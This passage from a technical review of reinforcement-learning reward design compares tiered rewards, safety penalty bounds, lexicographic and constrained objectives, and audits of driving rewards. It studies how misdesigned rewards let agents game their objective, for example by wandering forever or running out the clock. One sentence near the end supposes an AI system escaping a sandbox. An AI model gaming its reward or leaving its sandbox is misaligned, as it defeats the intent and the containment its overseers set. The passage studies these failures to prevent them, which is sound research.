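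Zhou and colleagues then started all Q-values at 100,000 so that every method would explore. Tiered Reward still learned fastest, and other discount factors from 0.85 to 0.99 gave similar results. They say they are not arguing that shaping is ineffective. The experiment is good evidence that tiers help, but weaker evidence that they beat a well-chosen shaping potential.

The next four tasks vary the number of tiers:

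- Chain: 90 states in a row, where 20% of moves go the wrong way.
- Grid: nine by nine, from one corner to the opposite one, where 20% of moves slip sideways.
- Frozen Lake: a grid with holes, where only a third of moves go in the intended direction.
- Wall Grid: a grid where the agent has to go round walls and avoid lava.

In Chain and Grid, the tiers depend on the distance to the goal, counted along rows and columns. In the other two, they depend on a weighted sum of the distances to the goal and to the start. Over 300 runs per setting with optimistic Q-values, the agent reached the goal sooner with more tiers. Tiered Reward was always faster than the action penalty and at least as fast as tier-based shaping. R-MAX, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and assumes that unfamiliar actions are as good as possible, gave similar results.

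These tests count the steps until the agent first reaches the goal. This measures exploration, and an agent can do well on it without yet having a good policy. It also leaves out how often the agent fell into a hole or the lava on the way, which would matter for a robot learning near real stairs.

### Neural networks and the scaling problem

Zhou and colleagues also trained neural networks on three MiniGrid tasks, in which the agent sees images of a grid. EmptyGrid is an open room. In FourRooms the agent must find gaps in walls, and in DoorKey it must fetch a key and open a door. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, and did 30 runs of 200,000 steps for each setting. They judged all agents by MiniGrid's original reward, which is 0 for failure and, for success, falls from 1 towards 0.1 as the agent takes longer.

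With three tiers, Tiered Reward learned fastest in all three tasks. In FourRooms, it started more slowly than tier-based shaping and overtook it later, and the results of all three methods varied widely between runs. The effect of adding tiers depended on the task:

| Task | Result with 3, 5, 7 and 9 tiers |
|---|---|
| EmptyGrid | more tiers made learning faster and more stable |
| DoorKey | 7 and 9 were similar, and much faster than 3 and 5 |
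| FourRooms | 5 was fastest, and each further increase slowed learning |

Neural networks learn poorly from very large rewards, so Zhou and colleagues scaled all rewards to lie between −1 and 0. This leaves the rewards of the upper tiers very close together. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 5, five tiers have rewards of 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505. After scaling, the tier next to the goal gives about −0.000001, which the network can hardly distinguish from the goal's 0. With nine tiers, it gives about −10⁻¹⁴. Zhou and colleagues therefore lowered γ to 0.5, which makes the five rewards 0, −5, −15, −35 and −75, or 0, −0.07, −0.2, −0.47 and −1 after scaling.

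They blame the decline in FourRooms on the same squeezing, and cite scaled rewards between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵. But those figures match γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.5, the smallest non-zero reward with nine tiers is −0.0039, which is small but within a computer's precision. The walls may also contribute, because the tiers in FourRooms depend on distance and not on the walls. With more tiers, the agent is more likely to have to step down a tier on its way to a gap, and the k-tier rule discourages every such step, as it does for the robot in the alcove. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

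Lowering γ also changes the task, because γ is part of the preference. It may have made the comparison with the action penalty less fair too. The published settings list γ = 0.5 for the MiniGrid runs and make no exception for the other rewards. Under the action penalty, an agent ten steps from the goal that wastes a step loses about 0.91 in return at γ = 0.99 but only 0.0015 at γ = 0.5. At the lower value, an agent without subgoals gets almost no signal that separates a good move from a wasted one, while an agent with tiers gets a signal each time it enters a new tier.

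### Designing rewards around the learner

In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) aims for rewards that preserve the optimal policy, are easy for people to interpret, and are informative, meaning that they speed up learning. In one method, an expert who already knows the optimal policy designs the reward once. In another, the expert keeps adjusting the reward to the learner's current policy. A third needs no expert, because the agent learns its own additional rewards and exploration bonuses during training. The first two methods share a drawback with the linear program of Sowerby and colleagues, which is that someone must know a good policy beforehand.

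Language models now write many reward functions by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites such systems for Minecraft and the racing game Gran Turismo. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes a program that searches a tree of candidate rewards. It trains a policy with each candidate, records the success rate and the value of each part of the reward during training, and has the language model write a new reward based on several earlier ones and their results. The search favours rewards that score well in the training environment, so it doesn't guarantee that they will work in another environment.

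The three-tier rule is still useful for checking such rewards. *RDA* instructs the language model to scale each part of the reward to between 0 and 1, take their weighted sum, and give "a large, one-time terminal reward" for success. If the weights add up to 1, an agent that stays just short of success can earn almost 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, doing so forever gives a discounted return of almost 100. With a terminal reward of 10, the agent would do better by never finishing the task, even though 10 is much larger than the reward for any single step.

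## Putting one harm before everything else

Choosing b/a assumes that the designer will accept some risk of a fall in exchange for an earlier arrival. For some harms, the designer won't accept any extra risk to save time. If a falling robot could kill someone at the foot of the stairs, for example, the designer may want it to take the safest route available and consider speed only when choosing between equally safe routes.

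### Why no fixed penalty is large enough

At γ = 0.9, the robot prefers Long to Short only if b/a is above 0.271/p − 1, where p is Short's risk of a fall. That threshold is 1.71 at p = 0.1, 26.1 at p = 0.01 and 270 at p = 0.001. No single penalty puts safety first in every environment, because whatever ratio the designer picks, Short is optimal if its risk is small enough. At a ratio of 1,000, for example, the robot takes Short whenever the risk is below about 1 in 3,700.

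Discounting causes a separate problem. As b/a grows, the agent comes close to minimising only X_o, the discounted obstacle arrival. A policy that is certain to fall at step 50 has an X_o of 0.005, while one with a 1% risk of falling at step 1 has an X_o of 0.009, so an agent that minimises X_o prefers the certain fall. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies both values by the same factor.

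### Penalties for deterministic environments

When outcomes are deterministic, the robot has no small risks to trade against speed. Under a three-tier reward, a run returns less than the waiting value W if it ends at an obstacle and at least W if it avoids obstacles. Any positive b is therefore enough to make the robot avoid the stairs if it can.

But many tasks also give rewards along the way. A running robot that earns a reward for every metre may earn the most by sprinting until it falls over. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large the penalty must be in such tasks. The engineer has to list the states that count as violations, but not those from which a violation has become inevitable. A car travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian is in one of these irrecoverable states.

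Let the task reward lie between r_min and r_max, and let a violation give −C at every step for ever. Suppose that after an unsafe action, a violation always follows within H steps. The most that the agent can earn from the unsafe action is r_max for H steps and −C afterwards, which adds up to

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H)/(1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever and earn at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

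C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

(Thomas and colleagues count H from the first irrecoverable state, not from the action that leads to it, so the exponent in their published formula is one too low.)

For rewards between 0 and 1, a horizon of ten steps and γ = 0.99, the penalty C only has to exceed 0.11. At γ = 0.9, it has to exceed 1.87 for the same horizon and 193 for a horizon of 50 steps. The required penalty grows quickly with the horizon because the agent discounts the violation but collects the task reward immediately.

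The bound requires the designer to know H and the range of rewards, but not the transitions. The agent still has to learn which actions are unsafe. Thomas and colleagues prove a version for an agent whose learned model predicts a set of possible next states. If the set always contains the true next state and the agent plans for the worst state in the set, the agent acts safely whenever some action has a high enough worst-case value.

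Their program departs from this theory by averaging over several learned models, because planning for the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. In four simulated tasks, including running and walking robots, its returns were similar to or better than those of several other safe-learning methods, and it had far fewer violations. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning.

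The argument doesn't extend easily to actions with random outcomes. In an outline in the paper's appendix, an action is irrecoverable if its risk is at least p, and q is the smallest chance that such an action causes a violation within H steps. The penalty exists only if qγ^H > p, but according to the same appendix, q can't exceed p. The condition can hold if every action is either much safer or much riskier than p, but that excludes the gradual range of risks that makes the robot's choice difficult.

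In *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) combine the same bound with a network that estimates the risk of each action and reduces the task reward accordingly. A setting called aggressiveness controls how much the agent favours performance over safety. They report considerably fewer violations than six other methods in seven simulated robot tasks, but their guarantee also assumes that violations don't depend on chance.

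### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows for chance in undiscounted tasks where every run ends in a safe or an unsafe state. It calls a policy safe if the policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending from every state. Such a policy may still fail often if failure is hard to avoid.

Their Minmax penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, one finds the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and the controllability is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The penalty is then

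(highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability,

or the size of the lowest reward if that is larger.

In their simplest example, an agent loses 1 per move and can reach the goal in two moves or an unsafe state in one. If the unsafe state carries no extra penalty, the agent goes there because it loses only 1. The diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of 2, which is exactly the value at which the agent's preference changes.

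For the robot, the formula gives a much larger penalty than necessary. Suppose every move gives −0.1 and the bay gives +1, so the last move into the bay gives 0.9 in total. If we leave out Wait, which never ends, the diameter is 6 and the controllability is 0.05, the difference in safety between Long and Middle. The formula then gives a penalty of 120, but Long is optimal at any penalty above 2.1. This contradicts the second half of the paper's theorem, that any penalty smaller than the formula's makes the optimal policy unsafe.

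The definition of controllability also causes trouble when the building has two equally safe routes, because controllability can then be zero and the formula gives no penalty. This can be fixed by instead using the smallest difference in risk between a safest policy and a less safe one. If the lowest reward is at most zero and the highest is at least zero, any penalty above (highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / difference is enough. This follows from comparing the most that the less safe policy could earn with the least that the safest one could. But when Short's risk falls to 0.1%, the difference falls to 0.001 and the penalty rises to 6,000. The formula therefore still has the penalty-size problem, since it recalculates the penalty for each environment.

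Calculating the diameter and the controllability requires knowing how every policy behaves, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty while it learns. The agent records the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest value minus the highest. Each failure can lower the estimated values and so increase the next penalty. This method takes only a few lines of code, but it treats the controllability as 1, which may be far too high when outcomes depend on chance. The theorem covers the formula but not this estimate.

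In a small grid with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice 25% of the time, larger fixed penalties slowed learning and smaller ones made the agent less safe. The learned penalty balanced learning speed and safety well, and it grew when random actions were more frequent.

In a harder test, a simulated robot had to drive to a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the run. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary learning algorithm and two that constrain the expected number of collisions. All three kept colliding fairly often, even though the limit for the two constrained algorithms was set to zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' method failed far less often but earned lower returns, partly because the task also rewarded the robot for moving towards the goal. The method treats every unsafe state as equally bad, so it can't express that hitting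 a person is worse than breaking a vase.

### Safety first, reward second

A designer can avoid searching for a large enough penalty by keeping safety and reward separate. Under a lexicographic order, the agent compares policies on safety first, and on reward only if they tie. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward generally can't reproduce such a ranking.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify the preferences that require putting one harm before everything else. They drop continuity from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three still lead to expected utility, except that each outcome's utility is a list of numbers compared in order.

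Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which states that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. This contradicts continuity. Suppose arriving at step 3 is better than arriving at step 6, and both are better than falling. Continuity requires some mixture of "step 3" and "fall" to be exactly as good as "step 6". But a mixture is better than "step 6" if the chance of a fall is zero and worse if the chance is any higher.

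If preferences between safe outcomes satisfy all four original axioms, two numbers are enough. The unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility. Using γ^t as the utility of arriving at step t gives the robot's behaviours these values:

| Behaviour | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 0.531 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −0.05 | 0.561 |
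| Short | −0.1 | 0.656 |
| Quit | −1 | 0 |

The table lists them from best to worst. Long is optimal, and would remain so as long as Short carried any risk at all.

This ranking doesn't guarantee Pareto-optimality, because it treats early and late falls as equally bad. If the robot can't avoid a 10% risk of falling, a policy that risks the fall at step 2 ties with an otherwise identical policy that risks it at step 20, even though the second policy dominates the first. The designer can fix this by using aX_g − bX_o, with positive a and b, as the second number. A policy that dominates another then ranks above it, because its chance of eventually falling is no higher and its second number is higher. So no policy can dominate an optimal one.

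Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that lexicographic problems, like ordinary MDPs, have a policy that uses neither randomness nor memory and is optimal from every starting state. Their proof requires a discount factor below 1 on every number in the list, but the chance of harm has no discount, so the proof doesn't cover their own safety ranking. The conclusion still holds in a finite MDP if the second number is discounted, because the agent can first discard every action that raises the lowest chance of harm it can achieve. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions is as safe as possible, and an ordinary planning algorithm can then find the one with the highest reward.

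### Learning with strict priorities

Discarding actions is practical when there are few of them and the agent knows the risks. It is harder when a neural network controls continuous movements. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts policy-gradient training, in which an algorithm repeatedly changes the network's parameters in the direction that most improves the return.

For each objective, the method calculates a direction g_i that improves it. It then looks for the direction d closest to the lowest-priority objective's direction, subject to g_i · d ≥ 0 for every objective, so that a small enough step makes none of them worse. Suppose the direction for safety is (1, 0) and the direction for speed, which has lower priority, is (−1, 1). Following the speed direction would reduce safety. The closest permitted direction is (0, 1), which increases speed and leaves safety unchanged.

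Training can get stuck if the method always includes every objective, because there may be no permitted directions left, or none that improve safety. Qiu and colleagues' method therefore picks a random number N before each update and trains only on the N most important objectives. They prove that training converges under standard assumptions, but the resulting policy may be only locally optimal, so the network may never become as safe as it could be.

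They tested the method in a two-dimensional navigation task where the agent has to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. Over ten runs, the average scores were:

| Method | Obstacle score (0 is best) | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| LPA, an earlier lexicographic method | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO, another earlier method | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG without random N | −12 | 704 |
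| LPPG | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle. Doing so lowered its goal score by about 40%, which is the right tradeoff under the stated priorities.

A second experiment was less convincing. A simulated humanoid had to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority. Compared with ordinary training on a weighted sum, the lexicographic method did much better on forward movement (108 against 62) and used less energy, but scored slightly lower on staying upright (543 against 571). Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower score to training on the top objective only part of the time. The difference is within the variation between runs, but a designer who ranks staying upright first would not want any loss there.

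### Limits on expected harm

Engineers more often set a limit on harm. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its expected return subject to a limit on some expected harm. For example, it may fall in at most 5% of runs.

With this limit and X_g as the return, Middle is allowed and has an X_g of 0.561. But a robot that tosses a fair coin between Short and Long also falls in 5% of runs, and its X_g is 0.594, so the best policy is random. If the robot loses a fixed, undiscounted amount for each fall, it always takes Short when the penalty is below 1.25 and always takes Long when it is above. At exactly 1.25, every mixture of the two ties, so no fixed penalty singles out the best policy. Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty during training until the agent meets the limit, have to find the mixture around such a point.

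This behaviour violates the independence axiom. The limit rules out Short, so Long is better than Short. Under the axiom, mixing each equally with Long should preserve that ranking, but the mixture of Short and Long is better than Long alone. Shakerinava and colleagues use this violation to explain why constrained problems may need random policies, while lexicographic ones don't.

The best policy may also depend on where other runs start. Suppose half of all runs begin in a corridor where a 10% risk of falling is unavoidable. Those runs use up the whole 5% allowance, so a robot that starts at the usual place must now take Long every time, even though its own situation hasn't changed.

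A limit gives the agent no reason to be safer than the limit requires. If someone blocks the way to the bay, every policy has an X_g of zero, and a robot that walks down the stairs in one run out of twenty is still optimal. A three-tier reward prevents this. With this reward, any policy that dominates a permitted one also meets the limit and has a higher return, so an optimal policy can't be dominated.

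If some policy never causes harm, a limit of zero gives the same result as the lexicographic order. If every policy carries some risk, no policy meets a limit of zero, but the lexicographic order still ranks the least risky first.

### Dead ends

Planning researchers face a similar problem when an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest cost, measured in time or fuel, for example. A dead end is a state from which the agent can't reach any goal, like the foot of the stairs. If costs continue there forever, any policy that might reach a dead end has an infinite expected cost. This works well if some policy is certain to reach the goal, because only such policies have a finite expected cost. If every route has some risk, they all have the same infinite expected cost.

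One remedy is a finite penalty for dead ends. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of F, the expected penalty is 3 + pF for Short and 6 for Long, so Long is better when F is above 3/p. This threshold is 30 when the risk p is 10% and 3,000 when it is 0.1%. A finite penalty can also encourage the agent to give up. With F = 30, a robot 40 steps from the bay gets a smaller total penalty by falling down the stairs at once (31) than by walking there safely (40).

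Another option is to maximise the probability of ever reaching the goal, and then minimise the expected cost in the runs that reach it. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for deterministic systems with an ordinary undiscounted reward. The agent receives α for reaching the goal, and breaking a safety rule ends the run with a penalty larger than α. The designer scales the costs so that the total cost of any successful run is less than α. Every successful run then has a positive return, and every other run has a return of at most zero.

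The designer has to know the highest cost of a successful run. Ni and colleagues estimate it by first training agents to finish as quickly as possible within the safety rules. They prefer this to choosing a huge reward for reaching the goal, because very large rewards and penalties can make training unstable.

If reaching the goal comes first, discounting the other penalties can leave the robot with no optimal policy. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for entering the bay and none for waiting outside. If γ is 0.9, waiting k steps reduces the discounted penalty to 0.9^k without reducing the probability of eventually arriving. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting for ever means never arriving, so no policy is optimal. An undiscounted penalty for every step removes this problem.

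The GUBS criterion (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics) lies between a finite penalty and strict priority. A run's utility is u(cost), plus a bonus K if the run reaches the goal, where u falls from 1 towards 0 as the cost rises. Since u is at most 1, the optimal policy's probability of reaching the goal is at most 1/K below the highest possible, which is one percentage point when K = 100. With the same K, and u equal to 0.9 to the power of the number of steps, the robot takes Short only when its risk is below about 0.2%.

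The bonus stays the same over time but u shrinks, so the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated, and the state has to include that cost. GUBS also gives Wait and Quit the same utility because neither reaches the bay, so it doesn't guarantee Pareto-optimal behaviour unless the designer adds a penalty for falling.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What it guarantees | What the designer must know | Cost in learning |
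|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed three-tier reward | no policy dominates the optimal one, but it may accept small risks | which states are goals and obstacles | none beyond ordinary training |
| Penalty bound without chance | no avoidable violation | the range of rewards, and how soon a violation follows an unsafe action | larger penalties slow learning |
| Minmax penalty, repaired formula | the lowest possible chance of an unsafe ending | run lengths and the smallest difference in risk | the penalty may be far larger than necessary |
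| Minmax penalty, learned | nothing proven when outcomes depend on chance | which states are unsafe | the agent learns the penalty by failing |
| Lexicographic order | the lowest possible chance of harm, then the best reward | the order of priorities | special algorithms, which may find only a local optimum |
| Constraint | expected harm within the limit | an acceptable limit | the policy may have to be random |
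| Goal first, cost second | the highest possible chance of reaching the goal | which states are goals | special planning methods when outcomes depend on chance |
| GUBS | a chance of reaching the goal within 1/K of the highest | K and u | the state must include the cost so far |

None of these guarantees limits how many times the agent falls during training.

### Negligible risks

Strict priority lets a negligible risk outweigh any delay. If Short's risk were one in a billion and Long took a year, the robot would still take Long. Strict priority also ranks Wait above every route with any risk, and real floors are never perfectly safe, so the robot might never leave its starting point. Learning makes the problem worse, because an agent's risk estimates for two equally safe routes will almost never be exactly equal. Random errors in those estimates would then determine the route, and speed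 would hardly ever matter.

Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that can't be traded off against each other, and that such cases may be uncommon. One possible use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that it must not leave. If the system can do useful work there without any risk of escape, strict priority is easier to defend than it is for a robot that has to cross a real building.

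A common compromise is to treat policies as equally safe if their risks are within some margin of the lowest. With a margin of five percentage points and no randomising, the robot chooses Middle, because Middle is just within the margin of Long and arrives sooner. If Long and Wait become unavailable, Middle becomes the safest behaviour left, which brings Short within the margin, so the robot takes Short. It now chooses Short over Middle even though neither route has changed. Limiting risk to 5% avoids this, because it rules out Short in both cases.

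The designer can also return to a finite penalty and decide which risks are too small to matter. If p is the smallest risk that should outweigh any delay, setting b/a to (1 − p)/p is enough to make the robot choose a safe route over Short, however long the safe route is. If p is one in a million, the ratio is 999,999. The three-tier guarantee still holds, but most training software would not work well with a reward of −999,999 for the staircase and +1 for the bay.

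## Checking the reward and the trained policy

Training software often changes rewards before the agent receives them, for example to keep numbers like −999,999 away from a neural network. The designer should therefore recompute the three-tier inequalities from the rewards that reach the learning algorithm, using the discount factor and termination rule that the program actually applies. These details are easy to lose track of. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) closely examined ten papers on learning to drive, and only one fully stated its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step length.

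### Faults in the training code

Suppose the designer sets the rewards at −4 for the staircase, −0.1 for each step on the floor and 0 for the bay. At γ = 0.9, the waiting value W is −1, a is 1 and b is 3, so the rewards satisfy the rule and the robot takes Long. The table shows the effects of three small changes. The last column gives the result when someone has blocked the way to the bay, leaving only Wait and Quit.

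| Change | W | a | b | Best behaviour | Best if the bay is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 1 | 3 | Long | Wait |
| add 0.2 to every reward | 1 | −0.8 | 4.8 | Wait | Wait |
| clip rewards at −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Short | Wait and Quit tie |
| raise γ to 0.99 | −10 | 10 | −6 | Long | Quit |

Adding 0.2 to every reward has the same effect as the earlier bonus for staying upright. Wandering forever returns 1, while Long returns only 0.575, so the robot never goes to the bay.

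Clipping replaces every reward below −1 with −1. Here it changes only the staircase reward, which removes the entire weight on obstacles. Short now has a return of −0.344 and Long has −0.469, so the robot switches to Short and falls in one run out of ten, whereas before it never fell.

The higher discount factor is harder to notice, because the robot still takes Long unless someone blocks the way to the bay.

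Some programs also repeat each chosen action for several steps and add up the rewards, but apply γ only once per choice. With four repeats, each choice on the floor gives −0.4, so W falls to −4 and b is again zero.

The designer can catch all of these faults by sending three scripted runs through the real training code and recording the rewards that the learner receives. In the first run, the robot stands still for N steps. In the second it reaches the bay at step t, and in the third it falls at step t. If the discounted returns are G_wait, G_goal and G_fall, then

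W = G_wait/(1 − γ^N), a = (G_goal − W)/γ^t and b = (W − G_fall)/γ^t.

With clipping, for example, a fall at step 1 produces rewards of −0.1 and −1, which add up to −1 after discounting. That equals W, so b is zero, whatever value the configuration file sets for it. The scripted runs should continue for a few steps after arrival to check that the software stops giving rewards.

Time limits need a separate test. Suppose the bay gives −0.5, the floor gives −0.1 and γ is 0.9. W is −1, so a is 0.5 and the rule holds. Now the software stops every run after three steps and treats this as a real ending. A robot that stands still until time runs out returns

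−0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −0.271,

while one that reaches the bay at step 2 returns −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.405 = −0.595. The robot therefore learns to run out the clock.

If the limit exists only to keep training runs short, the learner should add its estimate of the return that would have followed the cutoff. For a robot that would have kept waiting, this is 0.729 × (−1), which brings the total back to −1. If the deadline is real, the state has to include the time remaining, and the designer has to compare the bay with a finite wait instead of an endless one. A background reward of zero avoids the problem in both cases, because waiting then returns zero however long it lasts.

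### Ranking hand-written behaviours

Rewards can satisfy the inequalities and still imply trade-offs that the designer would reject. The designer can check for this quickly, without any training, by writing down a few behaviours, calculating their returns and comparing the resulting ranking with their own.

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published driving rewards. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail. Nine of those ten gave enough information to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car a higher return.

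They then asked how much risk each reward tolerates. If a successful trip, staying parked and a crash have returns of G_success, G_parked and G_crash, the reward is neutral between driving and staying parked when the chance p of success satisfies

G_parked = p × G_success + (1 − p) × G_crash.

If a car completes a trip of d kilometres with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, it has one collision every (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × d kilometres on average. For a ten-kilometre trip and p = 0.9, that is one every 95 kilometres.

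Under even the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 would, and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A possible defence is that a harsh penalty for crashing would stop an agent that is still learning from driving at all. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

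The same test shows that the robot, with a = 1 and b = 3, prefers setting out to standing still whenever the risk of a fall is below 25%, if both outcomes would come at the same step. A designer who finds this threshold too high needs a larger b/a, even though the current ratio is valid.

Knox and colleagues calculate returns without discounting, because they regard γ as a tool for learning, not part of the task. For a Tiered Reward, this can produce false alarms. Under the rewards of −4, −0.1 and 0, standing still for 100 steps returns −10 without discounting, while falling at step 1 returns −4.1, so the reward seems to favour the fall. At γ = 0.9, standing still returns −1.0 and falling returns −3.7, so the robot stays where it is. The designer should therefore calculate returns with the agent's γ.

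Two of Knox and colleagues' other checks concern how the reward was designed. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers in detail, and none of the eight that included hints separated them from the real objective. Such hints can discourage good driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well.

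*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and argues that driving is too complex for people to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour. People can't do a complete check by hand, but a single pair of behaviours that the reward ranks in the wrong order proves a fault, and the parked car example was easy to think of.

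### Trial and error by experts

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched as 30 people with training in reinforcement learning designed a reward for an agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its task was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

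Booth and colleagues computed the optimal policy for each submitted reward to separate bad rewards from bad learning. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. 53% of the participants submitted a reward that failed in at least one arrangement.

Most participants had scored each state by how good it seemed and ignored how the scores would add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The agent's best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step, even though each number looks reasonable. The robot with a bonus for staying upright fails in the same way.

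Trial and error also tied rewards to one learning set-up. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 had earlier abandoned a reward that did much better with one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 rewards at different discount factors (γ) and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation mixes two effects, since changing γ alters both the optimal policy and the speed of learning. Either way, a reward that passed its tests needs testing again after γ changes.

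### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of rankings into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some pairs of runs, or of probability distributions over runs, and the program ranks the same pairs by expected return. The coefficient is

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

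where P is the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q is the number that they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ the pairs that only the person ties. The result lies between −1 and 1. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect it when the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states, and the person may leave pairs out, so it can be used with a partial order.

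In one example, a car gets 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A sensible person would rather leave the car parked. These four behaviours form six pairs, and the reward and the person agree on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without the risky policy, they would agree on all three remaining pairs and the coefficient would be 1. The list of behaviours therefore has to include some risky policies to reveal a bad trade-off between success and harm.

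For the robot, the step-by-step order ranks five pairs. The original rewards of −4, −0.1 and 0 get all five right and score 1. With 0.2 added to every reward, only the comparison of Long and Wait is wrong, and the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. With clipping, Wait and Quit tie and the score is 4/√20 = 0.89. Both faults are serious despite these scores, because adding 0.2 stops the robot from ever working and clipping removes its reason to prefer standing still to falling. For pairs where one behaviour dominates the other, the designer should treat any score below 1 as a fault to find and fix. Intermediate scores are more informative for pairs that the order leaves open, where the person expresses a preference about trade-offs.

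Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for the food-and-water task, using a ranking of 12 runs as a guide. Looking at the rewards alone, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and a chart of the two rankings brought it to 95%. The ranking came from the task's true score, not from a person, so the study didn't test what happens when the expert is inconsistent or wrong.

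In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the rewards from the six practitioners who saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of runs on average, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The standard error for the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one reward worked almost always and the other four almost never. The result favours the coefficient, but a different outcome for just one reward in the smaller group would have changed the comparison substantially.

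Even with the coefficient, participants revised their weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also train rewards automatically to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. A designer who does this needs to check the reward on a fresh set of comparisons, because it will naturally agree with the set it was fitted to.

### Estimating the curves after training

After training, the designer can run the policy many times with exploration switched off and plot the cumulative curves. The estimate of G(t) is the share of runs that have reached a goal by step t, and the estimate of O(t) is the share that have hit an obstacle by then.

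A separate confidence interval for each step isn't enough, because with a hundred steps some intervals could easily miss the true curve. A standard result in statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives a margin for the whole curve at once. With n independent runs, the estimated curve stays within

√(ln(2/α)/(2n))

of the true one at every step, with probability at least 1 − α. For 95% confidence in both curves together, α can be 0.025 for each. The margin is then 15 percentage points with 100 runs, 4.7 with 1,000 and 1.5 with 10,000.

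These margins are wide compared with the risks that matter. Suppose the designer wants to know whether the trained policy falls less often than a reference policy, and the true rates are 5% and 10%, as for Middle and Short. With 95% confidence in all four curves, the bands don't separate until each policy has about 4,100 runs, even if every estimate is exact. A test of only the final number of falls needs fewer runs. For very rare harms, n runs without a harm put the risk below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand such runs are therefore consistent with a risk of up to about 0.3%, and showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million.

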